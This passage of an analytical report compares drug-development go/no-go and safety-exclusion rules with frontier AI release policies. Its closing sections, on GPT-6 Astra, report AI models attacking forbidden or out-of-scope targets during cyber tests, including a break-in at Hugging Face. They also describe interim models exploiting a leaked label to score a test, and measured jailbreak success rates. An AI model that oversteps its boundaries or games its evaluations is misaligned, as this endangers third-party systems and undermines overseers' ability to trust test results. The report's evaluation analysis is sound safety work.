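The cost formula helps explain the ranking. A useful drug has an 81% chance of passing phase 3 in this model, so a false stop forfeits an average of 0.81 × $2,500 million − $163 million, or about $1,860 million. A false go costs $163 million. The threshold for continuing is therefore about an 8% chance that the drug works. A drug that fails a trial with 50% power still has a 15% chance of working, so on these figures the trial is too weak to justify stopping. With 80% or 95% power, the chance falls below 8%, and stopping makes financial sense.

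The same reasoning explains an exception that Burt and colleagues report. If only 10% of the compounds work, a drug that fails the weak trial has a 5.5% chance of working, so the company can reasonably drop it. In that case, raising the power to 80% is worth the money only when the cost per participant is fairly low.

*Do strict decision criteria hamper productivity in the pharmaceutical industry?* uses a more detailed model, with 50,000 simulations for each scenario. The model includes the length of the trials, the years of sales before the patent expires, and revenue that grows with the size of the drug's effect. Projects had the highest net value under very lenient criteria, unless expected sales were low. When peak sales were $200 million a year and phase 3 cost about $260 million, a stricter criterion did better.

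The best threshold varied more under the paper's other measure, net value divided by cost. If every drug had either the full expected effect or none, the best two-sided significance threshold was about 0.2, which in the base case meant a go for any estimate above half the expected effect. If effects varied continuously, with many small and a few large, the best threshold was below 0.05. A likely reason is that many borderline results then come from drugs with small effects, which would earn little even if they reached the market.

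The models also differ on how large the early trial should be. Burt and colleagues favour larger phase 2 trials, but small ones generally did best in the more detailed model. Lindborg and colleagues (2014), whose work Burt and colleagues discuss, would keep the usual size and change the balance between the two kinds of error, with a false-positive rate of 15 to 35% and a false-negative rate of 5 to 15%. A company cannot learn from these results how many good drugs it has lost. Burt and colleagues describe the burden of false negatives as mostly hypothetical, and they rely on costs and effect sizes that companies often keep confidential.

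### How many drugs get through

Success rates can be used to partly check the models. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives rates for 2014 to 2023. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) quotes rates for 2011 to 2020 from an earlier analysis.

| Step | 2011–2020 | 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 52.0% | 47% |
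| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.9% | 28% |
| Phase 3 to application for approval | 57.8% | 55% |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 92% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9% | 6.7% |

The phase 3 rates are about twice the 25 to 30% in the FDA's public guide. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates did not change from the previous year. The chance that a drug entering phase 1 is eventually approved varies widely by disease, from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for blood disorder drugs, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the longer paper behind Norstella's summary.

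In the base scenario of Burt and colleagues, 16% of drugs pass phase 2 and 62% of those pass phase 3. In their most profitable scenario, the figures are 39% and 49%. The industry's rates, 28% and 55%, lie between the two. Companies may already be more lenient than the base scenario assumes, or they may start with better drugs. It is unclear which, because the industry's rates also include drugs that companies dropped for safety or commercial reasons, and they don't separate useless drugs from effective ones that failed phase 2 by chance.

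### The case for a stricter early gate

Some statisticians instead consider a false go the more serious error. *Multistage designs for phase II clinical trials*, a paper on cancer research, points out that a false go exposes more patients to an ineffective treatment and wastes funds. A false stop saves money and loses only the chance to study a treatment that might have been useful, and the paper reports that researchers often regard it as the less important error. De Martini (2020), cited in the paper on strict decision criteria, estimates that over 800,000 people a year may join phase 3 trials that fail. A good drug can also fail in phase 3, so not all of those failures are false gos, but a lenient early gate would send more patients into such trials.

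In most of the simulations that favour lenient criteria, the company can afford every phase 3 trial that looks worthwhile. If its budget is fixed, a false go may displace a good drug, and the cost of the false go should then include that drug's value. In the example with costs of 100 and 400, adding 300 for the displaced drug would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5.

Mallinckrodt and colleagues simulated this constraint with a combined budget of $5 billion for phases 2 and 3. In one strategy, the company spends as little as possible before proof of concept, about $5 million per drug plus $25,000 per patient, and $180 million afterwards. In the other, it does more work in parallel to save time, which raises the early fixed cost to $35 million and lowers the later cost to $150 million. The researchers tried one-sided type I error rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10% with power of 65%, 80% and 90%.

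When 30% of the drugs worked, the cheap early strategy produced the most approved drugs when it used the strictest type I error rate, 2.5%. The expensive early strategy did best with the highest power, 90%. A company with cheap early trials can replace a wrongly dropped drug with another candidate, so a false stop matters less than the $180 million it would waste on a false go. Losing a good drug is a greater setback when the company has already invested heavily in each one.

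Wiklund (2019), in *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development*, identifies another benefit of strict criteria. Fewer drugs reach the market, but the evidence for those that do is stronger. In his simulations, the average effect of the remaining drugs improves at each stage, but many effective drugs are still dropped.

### AstraZeneca's 5R framework

AstraZeneca's experience appears to support greater discipline early on. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) reports that in those years AstraZeneca brought more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average, and that they failed there more often. The review led to the 5Rs, a framework that asks whether a project has the right target in the body, the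 right tissue, the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential.

AstraZeneca later reported that the share of its drug candidates completing phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018). PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives 6% as the industry average used for comparison. The second period lasted only five years, while Schuhmacher and colleagues put the time from a first human trial to approval at eight to ten years. The 19% therefore almost certainly combines different drugs at different stages rather than following one group from beginning to end.

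The cause of the improvement is also hard to identify. AstraZeneca changed how it chose targets, used biomarkers, selected patients and tested safety at around the same time. *Six decades of evidence* notes that the results do not isolate the contribution of animal testing, which is the issue in dispute in that paper. Nor do they isolate the contribution of any other single change. Other companies improved too. *The endless frontier?* finds that fewer projects failed in phases that began in 2010–2013 than in 2000–2009, although the difference in phase 3 was not statistically significant. The 5R results also come from well-established targets and conventional types of drug, as BioCentury points out, so they may not extend to newer biology.

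Schuhmacher and colleagues report that AstraZeneca had 17 new drugs approved from 129 compounds in clinical trials between 2006 and 2022. That is 13.2%, close to the 14.3% average for 18 large companies. The rate combines years before and after the change, so it cannot confirm or refute the reported gain.

The rise from 4% to 19% in the share of AstraZeneca's candidates that completed phase 3 is weak evidence for a stricter go/no-go threshold. Although raising the threshold after phase 2 can increase the success rate of phase 3 trials by keeping out doubtful drugs, it cannot directly increase the share of all candidates that complete phase 3, because it only removes drugs that might have done so. AstraZeneca needed better candidates or better trials to increase that share.

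## How drug development rules out harm

After proof of concept, larger trials expose most false gos, but there is no equivalent check once a drug is on general sale. For some harms, regulators therefore presume that a drug causes them until the company has enough data to rule them out. This gate is closer to an AI release decision than the proof-of-concept gate is, because a false go puts a harmful product into general use.

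### The non-inferiority test

In a non-inferiority test, the company has to reject the null hypothesis that the new treatment is worse than the comparison by at least a stated amount, called the margin. Researchers often use the test for effectiveness, which is the subject of FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). When a good treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so the company shows that its drug is not much worse than the existing one. The same test works for side effects. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes the aim as showing that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction.

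Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data, and compare its worst end with the margin. If they measure harm as a ratio of risks, the upper end must lie below the margin. A treatment whose true risk is exactly at the margin passes only 2.5% of the time, whatever the size of the trial. A small trial produces a wide interval, so even a harmless drug may well fail, and a company that wants a go decision has to enroll more patients. In a test that presumes safety, a small trial instead makes a go decision more likely.

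### The 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs

Regulators approve drugs for type 2 diabetes on evidence that they lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Lowering blood sugar protects the small blood vessels, including those in the eyes and kidneys. But most people with diabetes die of heart disease or stroke, and a drug could lower blood sugar while damaging the heart.

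An FDA background paper for its advisers lists the findings that caused alarm about the heart risks of diabetes drugs (FDA, 2018). In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. In 2007, a combined analysis of about 40 trials linked rosiglitazone, then already on sale, to a 43% higher risk of heart attack. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) reports that the FDA's advisers voted 14–2 in 2008 to ask for a long-term heart safety trial, or equivalent evidence, for every new diabetes drug.

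The agency set out its rule that December in FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Companies had to count deaths from cardiovascular causes, heart attacks and strokes, and compare the rates with and without the drug. What happened next depended on the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio:

- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before it could apply for approval.
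- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if its benefits outweighed its risks, but the company generally had to run a further trial to bring the figure below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company generally needed no further heart trial.

The FDA also wanted the estimate itself to be reassuring, and said that an estimate of 1.5, for example, would not be, even with an upper bound below 1.8. A trial with about 465 events could produce an estimate of 1.5 with an interval from 1.25 to just under 1.8. The drug would then meet the limit even though the same data showed that it raised the risk.

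With two equal groups, a 90% chance that a drug with no effect on the heart will pass requires this many events:

Events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

This gives 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for a margin of 1.3, the same figures as in *Introductory Remarks*, slides that Chong (2018) presented with FDA colleagues. If 3% of patients have an event each year, the company needs 4,067 patient-years (one patient-year is one person followed for one year) for a margin of 1.8 and 20,367 for 1.3. A margin of 1.1 would take more than 154,000. Most of the advisers in 2008 thought a margin between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable. Setting the margin before approval at 1.8 let companies apply with a fifth of the events that 1.3 required.

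The same approximation gives the operating characteristics of the two limits:

| True hazard ratio | Passes the 1.8 limit, 122 events | Passes the 1.3 limit, 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no added risk) | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | under 0.1% |

A drug that raises the risk by 30% has a 44% chance of reaching the market under the first limit, leaving aside the FDA's judgement about the estimate itself. The second trial will almost certainly reveal the added risk, but it will take years. If a million people with a 1% annual risk took the drug in the meantime, it would cause about 3,000 additional deaths, heart attacks and strokes a year.

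Even so, the 1.8 limit required much more data than companies had been providing. The FDA found only 18 relevant events in the original trials of alogliptin, a diabetes drug under review when the guidance came out. With 18 events across two equal-sized groups, a drug that doubled the risk would show no statistically significant increase about 69% of the time. Even a harmless drug could meet the new limit with 18 events only if chance produced an estimate well below 1.0, because an estimate of exactly 1.0 would have an upper bound of 2.5.

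Enlarging a trial does not make up for running it badly. The EMA warns in its draft that a trial unable to detect real differences makes the treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the chance of a false pass. In a trial designed to show benefit, the same weakness does not make a false success more likely. Suppose a drug raises the risk by 80%, but half the patients assigned to it never take it. That group's risk is then about 40% higher than the comparison group's, and the chance of passing the 1.8 limit with 122 events rises from 2.5% to 28%.

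### What the trials found and what they cost

By October 2018, companies had completed the nine trials or pairs of trials that Chong and colleagues presented. The events are the ones counted in each trial's main outcome, which for lixisenatide and sitagliptin also included hospital admission for unstable angina.

| Drug | Patients | Events | Hazard ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) |
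| Alogliptin | 5,380 | 621 | 0.96 (0.80–1.16) |
| Sitagliptin | 14,671 | 1,690 | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) |
| Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 805 | 1.02 (0.89–1.17) |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) |
| Semaglutide | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58–0.95) |
| Exenatide | 14,752 | 1,744 | 0.91 (0.83–1.00) |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 772 | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) |
| Canagliflozin | 10,142 | 1,011 | 0.86 (0.75–0.97) |

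Every upper bound is below 1.3, and four drugs reduced the risk. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide to prevent cardiovascular deaths.

The trials also revealed harms outside the outcome the margin covered. In the saxagliptin trial, 289 patients on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo. Semaglutide was associated with more eye disease, 50 cases against 29, and canagliflozin with more amputations. Chong and colleagues note that none of these signals had appeared in the earlier phase 3 trials. Combining several outcomes can also hide differences between them. Empagliflozin's overall result came mainly from a 38% fall in cardiovascular deaths, while the estimate for non-fatal strokes was 24% higher than on placebo, although that increase could have been due to chance.

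A large trial of this kind could cost more than $500 million, according to a Duke University researcher quoted in Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018). Another speaker at the same meeting counted 26 trials with more than 190,000 patients. Regier and colleagues note that one large manufacturer had left diabetes research and that the high costs had led others to invest less. If nobody develops a drug because of these costs, that is a kind of false stop, but it won't appear in any trial's results.

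The ten experts Regier and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the trials were worthwhile. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist and the policy's architect, wanted to keep it because diabetes is common and good trials were lacking. Robert Eckel thought that phase 2 and phase 3 trials would reveal any meaningful safety problem, but the findings on heart failure, eye disease and amputation do not support this view. Two others called the policy a "problematic compromise" and would ideally have required the whole trial before approval. Critics could also point out that the FDA eventually exonerated rosiglitazone, the drug that did most to prompt the policy.

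In October 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 10–9 to keep asking for evidence on cardiovascular risk from every new diabetes drug, though most wanted changes, as Healio's *FDA committee narrowly supports continued CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018) reports. The agency withdrew the guidance in March 2020 and replaced it with a draft, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which sets minimum amounts of patient exposure to the drug instead of a risk ratio that every company must exclude. Phase 3 trials should provide at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, and the full safety data should cover 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart disease or chronic kidney disease. The FDA may still ask a company to exclude a particular risk when it has reason for concern.

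The new approach costs less but gives a weaker guarantee, because a company can meet an exposure minimum without showing that the drug's heart risk is below any stated limit.

### Zero events and the rule of three

Heart attacks are common enough among people with diabetes for researchers to compare two rates. Many serious side effects are so rare that a trial records none at all. Suppose n patients take a drug and each has the same independent probability p of a particular reaction. The chance that nobody has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

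(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30.

If none of the 200 patients who take a drug has a particular adverse reaction, the reaction's true rate could still be 1.5%. For a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 200 patients is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. A company would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing one. The uncertainty is greater for any subgroup because it contains fewer patients. If 40 of the 200 patients are elderly, the rate among the elderly could be as high as 7.5%.

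The rule assumes that researchers notice every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients before accepting a report of zero events. If doctors recognise only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. A reaction that takes three years to develop will not appear in a six-month trial of any size.

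Harm is also harder to rule out when it occurs without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller already in use, with 1,250 patients planned. If none of those patients had had a liver event, the researchers could have concluded that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 such events even if the drug caused none, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not received it.

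The diabetes trials also produced a series of clean results, since none of the nine drugs raised the risk of the main outcome. But even if 28% of new diabetes drugs were harmful, nine clean results in a row would still occur one time in 20. (The sample is too small for the 3/n approximation, so this figure comes from the exact equation.) Drugs of the same class also tend to behave alike, so these results count for less than nine independent ones would. The record is therefore weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary. The rule may also have discouraged companies from bringing forward drugs that would have failed.

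### The first people to take a drug

Before anyone has taken a drug, n is zero and the rule of three cannot be applied. Researchers have to rely on laboratory and animal data, and they limit the harm a mistake can do. They start with a dose well below the one they expect to be useful. They also stagger the dosing, treating one volunteer and waiting before treating the next.

A trial in London on 13 March 2006 showed what can happen when these precautions are inadequate. It tested TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The drug acted on CD28, a molecule on the surface of the immune system's T cells. According to *Living in LALA land?*, scientists already knew that antibodies of this kind could make cells multiply and release inflammatory substances, and the developers had chosen TGN1412 for its particularly strong signal. Experiments in mice and monkeys had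 not revealed a danger.

*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes a trial in which six healthy young men received the drug of that name at a dose 500 times smaller than the one found safe in animals. The researchers gave the infusions only minutes apart, too soon to see how the first man reacted. All six developed a cytokine storm, a massive release of inflammatory substances, and went into intensive care with several organs failing. Some suffered permanent injury.

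The 500-fold reduction offered little protection because it started from a dose that was safe in monkeys, not humans. Scientists later attributed the misleading result partly to differences in CD28 between the two species. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers had probably underestimated the role of another part of the antibody. Like a badly run non-inferiority trial, the animal tests could not have detected the harm. Better tests may be possible, since *Identification of Novel Modalities Through Bibliometric Analysis* cites later work in which mice with natural gut bacteria reproduced human immune responses much more closely than laboratory mice did.

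In 2007, after an inquiry led by Gordon Duff, European regulators issued a guideline on first-in-human trials, which they revised in 2017. For a high-risk drug, researchers now also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, partly from tests on human cells, and use it to set the starting dose. They are expected to leave enough time between the first volunteers for a reaction to appear.

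With staggered dosing, TGN1412 would probably have injured one man instead of six. Staggering limits the damage but does little to show that a drug is safe. If six volunteers have no reaction, the true reaction rate could still be as high as 39%. It also doesn't help with harms that develop slowly. In a phase 2 trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that Attarwala also reviews, five patients died from toxicity that became apparent only after weeks of treatment.

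### Surveillance after approval

Trials before approval are too small to find rare harms, so regulators keep collecting evidence while a drug is on sale. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects. These reports can reveal a reaction that no trial detected, but they cannot reliably show how often it happens because many cases go unreported.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators advise companies to use the rule of three to estimate the frequency of a reaction that no trial patient had. The estimate can be far too high. If none of 3,000 trial patients had the reaction, the company would assign it a frequency of up to one in 1,000, even if the true rate was one in 100,000.

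Side-effect reports are least useful for detecting a modest increase in a common problem. For example, a doctor whose diabetic patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the drug. Under a 2007 law, the FDA can require a company to study a serious risk after approval. For diabetes drugs, Chong shows that the FDA said only a clinical trial would be sufficient, not an observational study. The 1.3 limit depended on this power, because a company whose drug is already approved has less reason to finish an expensive trial that might count against the drug.

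### Accelerated approval

The FDA can also approve a drug before the company has shown that it helps patients. Under the accelerated approval pathway, a drug for a serious condition may qualify through its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure such as tumour shrinkage. The law requires that this effect be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. Companies use the same phrase at proof of concept, but only the FDA's judgement leads to permission to sell the drug.

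Large trials have shown that lowering HbA1c in diabetes reduces small-vessel disease, so HbA1c can support ordinary approval for controlling blood sugar. Accelerated approval instead relies on a surrogate whose link to clinical benefit is still unproven, and the company usually has to run a confirmatory trial after the drug goes on sale.

Confirmatory trials for drugs given accelerated approval are often late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed 278 accelerated approvals and found that 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, including 35 with at least one trial past its original completion date. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical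 benefit for 20 of them, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Another 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were unresolved.

A drug may keep its approval for years after it clearly fails a trial. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 because it appeared to reduce premature births. In 2019 a larger trial found that it neither reduced them nor improved the babies' health, but the drug kept its approval until 2023.

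At the end of 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a company have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, while the company still has a strong incentive to start it. Companies must report on their progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out with due diligence.

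## How frontier developers decide on release today

Developers of frontier models assume the worst about some dangerous abilities, as drug regulators do about some harms, but the developers are judging their own models. Each developer writes its own policy, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's handling of two models in August and September 2026 is the fullest public example, since the company released one and withheld the other within a month.

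### What the policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. The company applied the April 2025 version to the models it released in September 2026.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help |
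| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Speeds up research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

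OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical capability must also meet that standard during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The company compiles the evidence into one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

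In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds.

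Anthropic's equivalent, its Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, citing the risk that less careful rivals would carry on. The February revision covers help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model with access to important systems, and the automation of research. It relies on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic describes what its models can do, what protections are in place and how much risk it thinks remains.

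Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework set them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reached one of these levels, the company had to review its safeguards before releasing it externally. Google also used alert thresholds, which a model would reach before the critical level.

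Crossing a capability threshold mainly determines how much the developer has to show about its safeguards.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections its policy then required for a model that could substantially help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in all its earlier models. It activated the protections because it could not do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability. The protections included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related help and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic said it might relax them if further tests cleared the model.

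Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of task. A model that solves 20 out of 50 tasks scores 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the developer cannot rule out 50%. A model that solves 15 out of 50 has an upper bound of about 44%, so the developer can rule out 50%. The developer can also rule it out for a model that scores 40% on 200 tasks, because the larger sample lowers the upper bound to about 47%.

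This resembles the non-inferiority test for drugs, with danger as the null hypothesis. The FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs stated both a margin and a level of confidence, but the developers' policies describe most of their thresholds in words and set no level of confidence at which an ability counts as ruled out. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the same results rule out an ability.

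A confidence interval also accounts only for chance. Evaluators may have failed to draw out the model's best performance, and OpenAI accepts that its evaluations give a lower bound on what a model can do. If so, adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave the score too low.

A precautionary classification is a smaller setback for an AI developer than a rejected drug is for a drug company. The developer has to strengthen safeguards and accept some delay, and the model refuses legitimate users more often, but the developer can still release it. That makes it easier to presume danger when the evidence is unclear. It also makes the protection depend on a sound judgement that the safeguards are adequate, and the "cannot rule out" standard does not apply to that judgement.

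### Was GPT-6 Astra a Critical model?

OpenAI had classified its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High or lower in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations.

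OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, in which it takes actions with tools. It also said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. The company was already under pressure over an incident that did not involve Astra, in which another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

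By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. The highest success rate on the second test was 31.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests.

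OpenAI's specialists also gave Astra two well-protected real targets, a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model but offered no expertise or hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release, and less than 12 hours to break into the core of the operating system.

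Irregular, a security company, tested Astra independently and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

These results clearly show a large improvement, but it is less clear whether they meet the definition, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's own specialists tested two, so the company had to judge how far success on those would extend to others. Irregular's results could have supported a lower classification, but OpenAI chose the higher one out of caution.

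OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the evidence as a whole that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September, were below the Critical threshold. On the test built from recent flaws, GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time and Luna never succeeded. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Sol about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already placed below Critical, and considered Luna weaker. The conclusion relied heavily on the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, so an error in classifying that model could carry over to its successors.

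### Numerical thresholds in biology

In biology, OpenAI compares scores with what it calls indicative thresholds. It used four tests to decide whether Astra was High.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually requires hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
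| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are estimates of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. The 80% in the third row is the score for giving the most common expert answer to every question. Since Astra's training made it refuse many questions, OpenAI also counted refusals as correct to get an upper limit on its ability. That puts Astra above three thresholds instead of two. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, and says further laboratory studies could change this.

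The company ran four harder tests for the Critical threshold in biology, and Astra did not reach the indicative value on any of them. It came closest in predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the indicative value of 0.600. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the test used 1,100 variants and, by a rough calculation, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.57.

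The thresholds are much less certain. OpenAI describes all four as preliminary. For three of them, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and said that setting a value was difficult. It had also just retired two older tests for the Critical level. In one, some interim versions of the model had used a label left in the test environment to work out how many of the answers were right.

OpenAI ran five evaluations of AI self-improvement and concluded that Astra was below High. In one of them, Astra solved 32 of 41 real debugging problems from the company's research. That score of 78% was below the indicative threshold, but its 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so this test alone could statistically rule out the ability only if the threshold were above 88%. OpenAI appears to have compared the threshold with the score itself, which is a weaker standard than "cannot rule out"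 implies.

### Were the safeguards sufficient?

Because Astra was classified as Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI had to control two risks. People might use Astra to carry out attacks, or Astra might attack something without being asked. On 1 September the company judged that its safeguards against both were sufficient for release.

The best-known figure on misuse comes from OpenAI's tests of Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's trained refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of those that asked for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is far too large to be chance. The 95% intervals are 88.4 to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9 to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly the width that 350 independent prompts would produce.

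The comparison favors Astra, though, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so those models were expected to score low. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the result more informative, but even those prompts were not written to defeat Astra.

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the test left out the classifiers, account checks and monitoring that OpenAI adds when the model is in use. Four outside companies tested the full system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which the company then addressed.

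Stronger refusals also block some legitimate requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. In cybersecurity, defenders need to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited so they can decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations with its standard safeguards, and 92% for vetted users.

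To study the second risk, OpenAI built a test from the kind of task that had led to the Hugging Face incident. The model received extremely difficult cybersecurity problems, with an easier but forbidden target nearby. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs (rounded up to 56% in OpenAI's announcement), while Astra never did. When OpenAI repeated the comparison with a slightly updated test on 22 September, the rates were 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Astra.

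In the updated test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the assigned problem legitimately 0.3% of the time, which implies at least 286 runs. If Astra had as many runs, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its true rate at about 1%. That bound applies only to the situation OpenAI tested, which had two forbidden targets and a narrow set of problems. OpenAI warns that the result does not show Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

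A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was much less reassuring. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using it, this fell to 2 of 500. The institute did not know how far Astra's behaviour depended on its suspicion that the setting was simulated. Even so, the contrast with OpenAI's count of zero suggests that Astra's restraint depends considerably on how clearly the boundary is marked.

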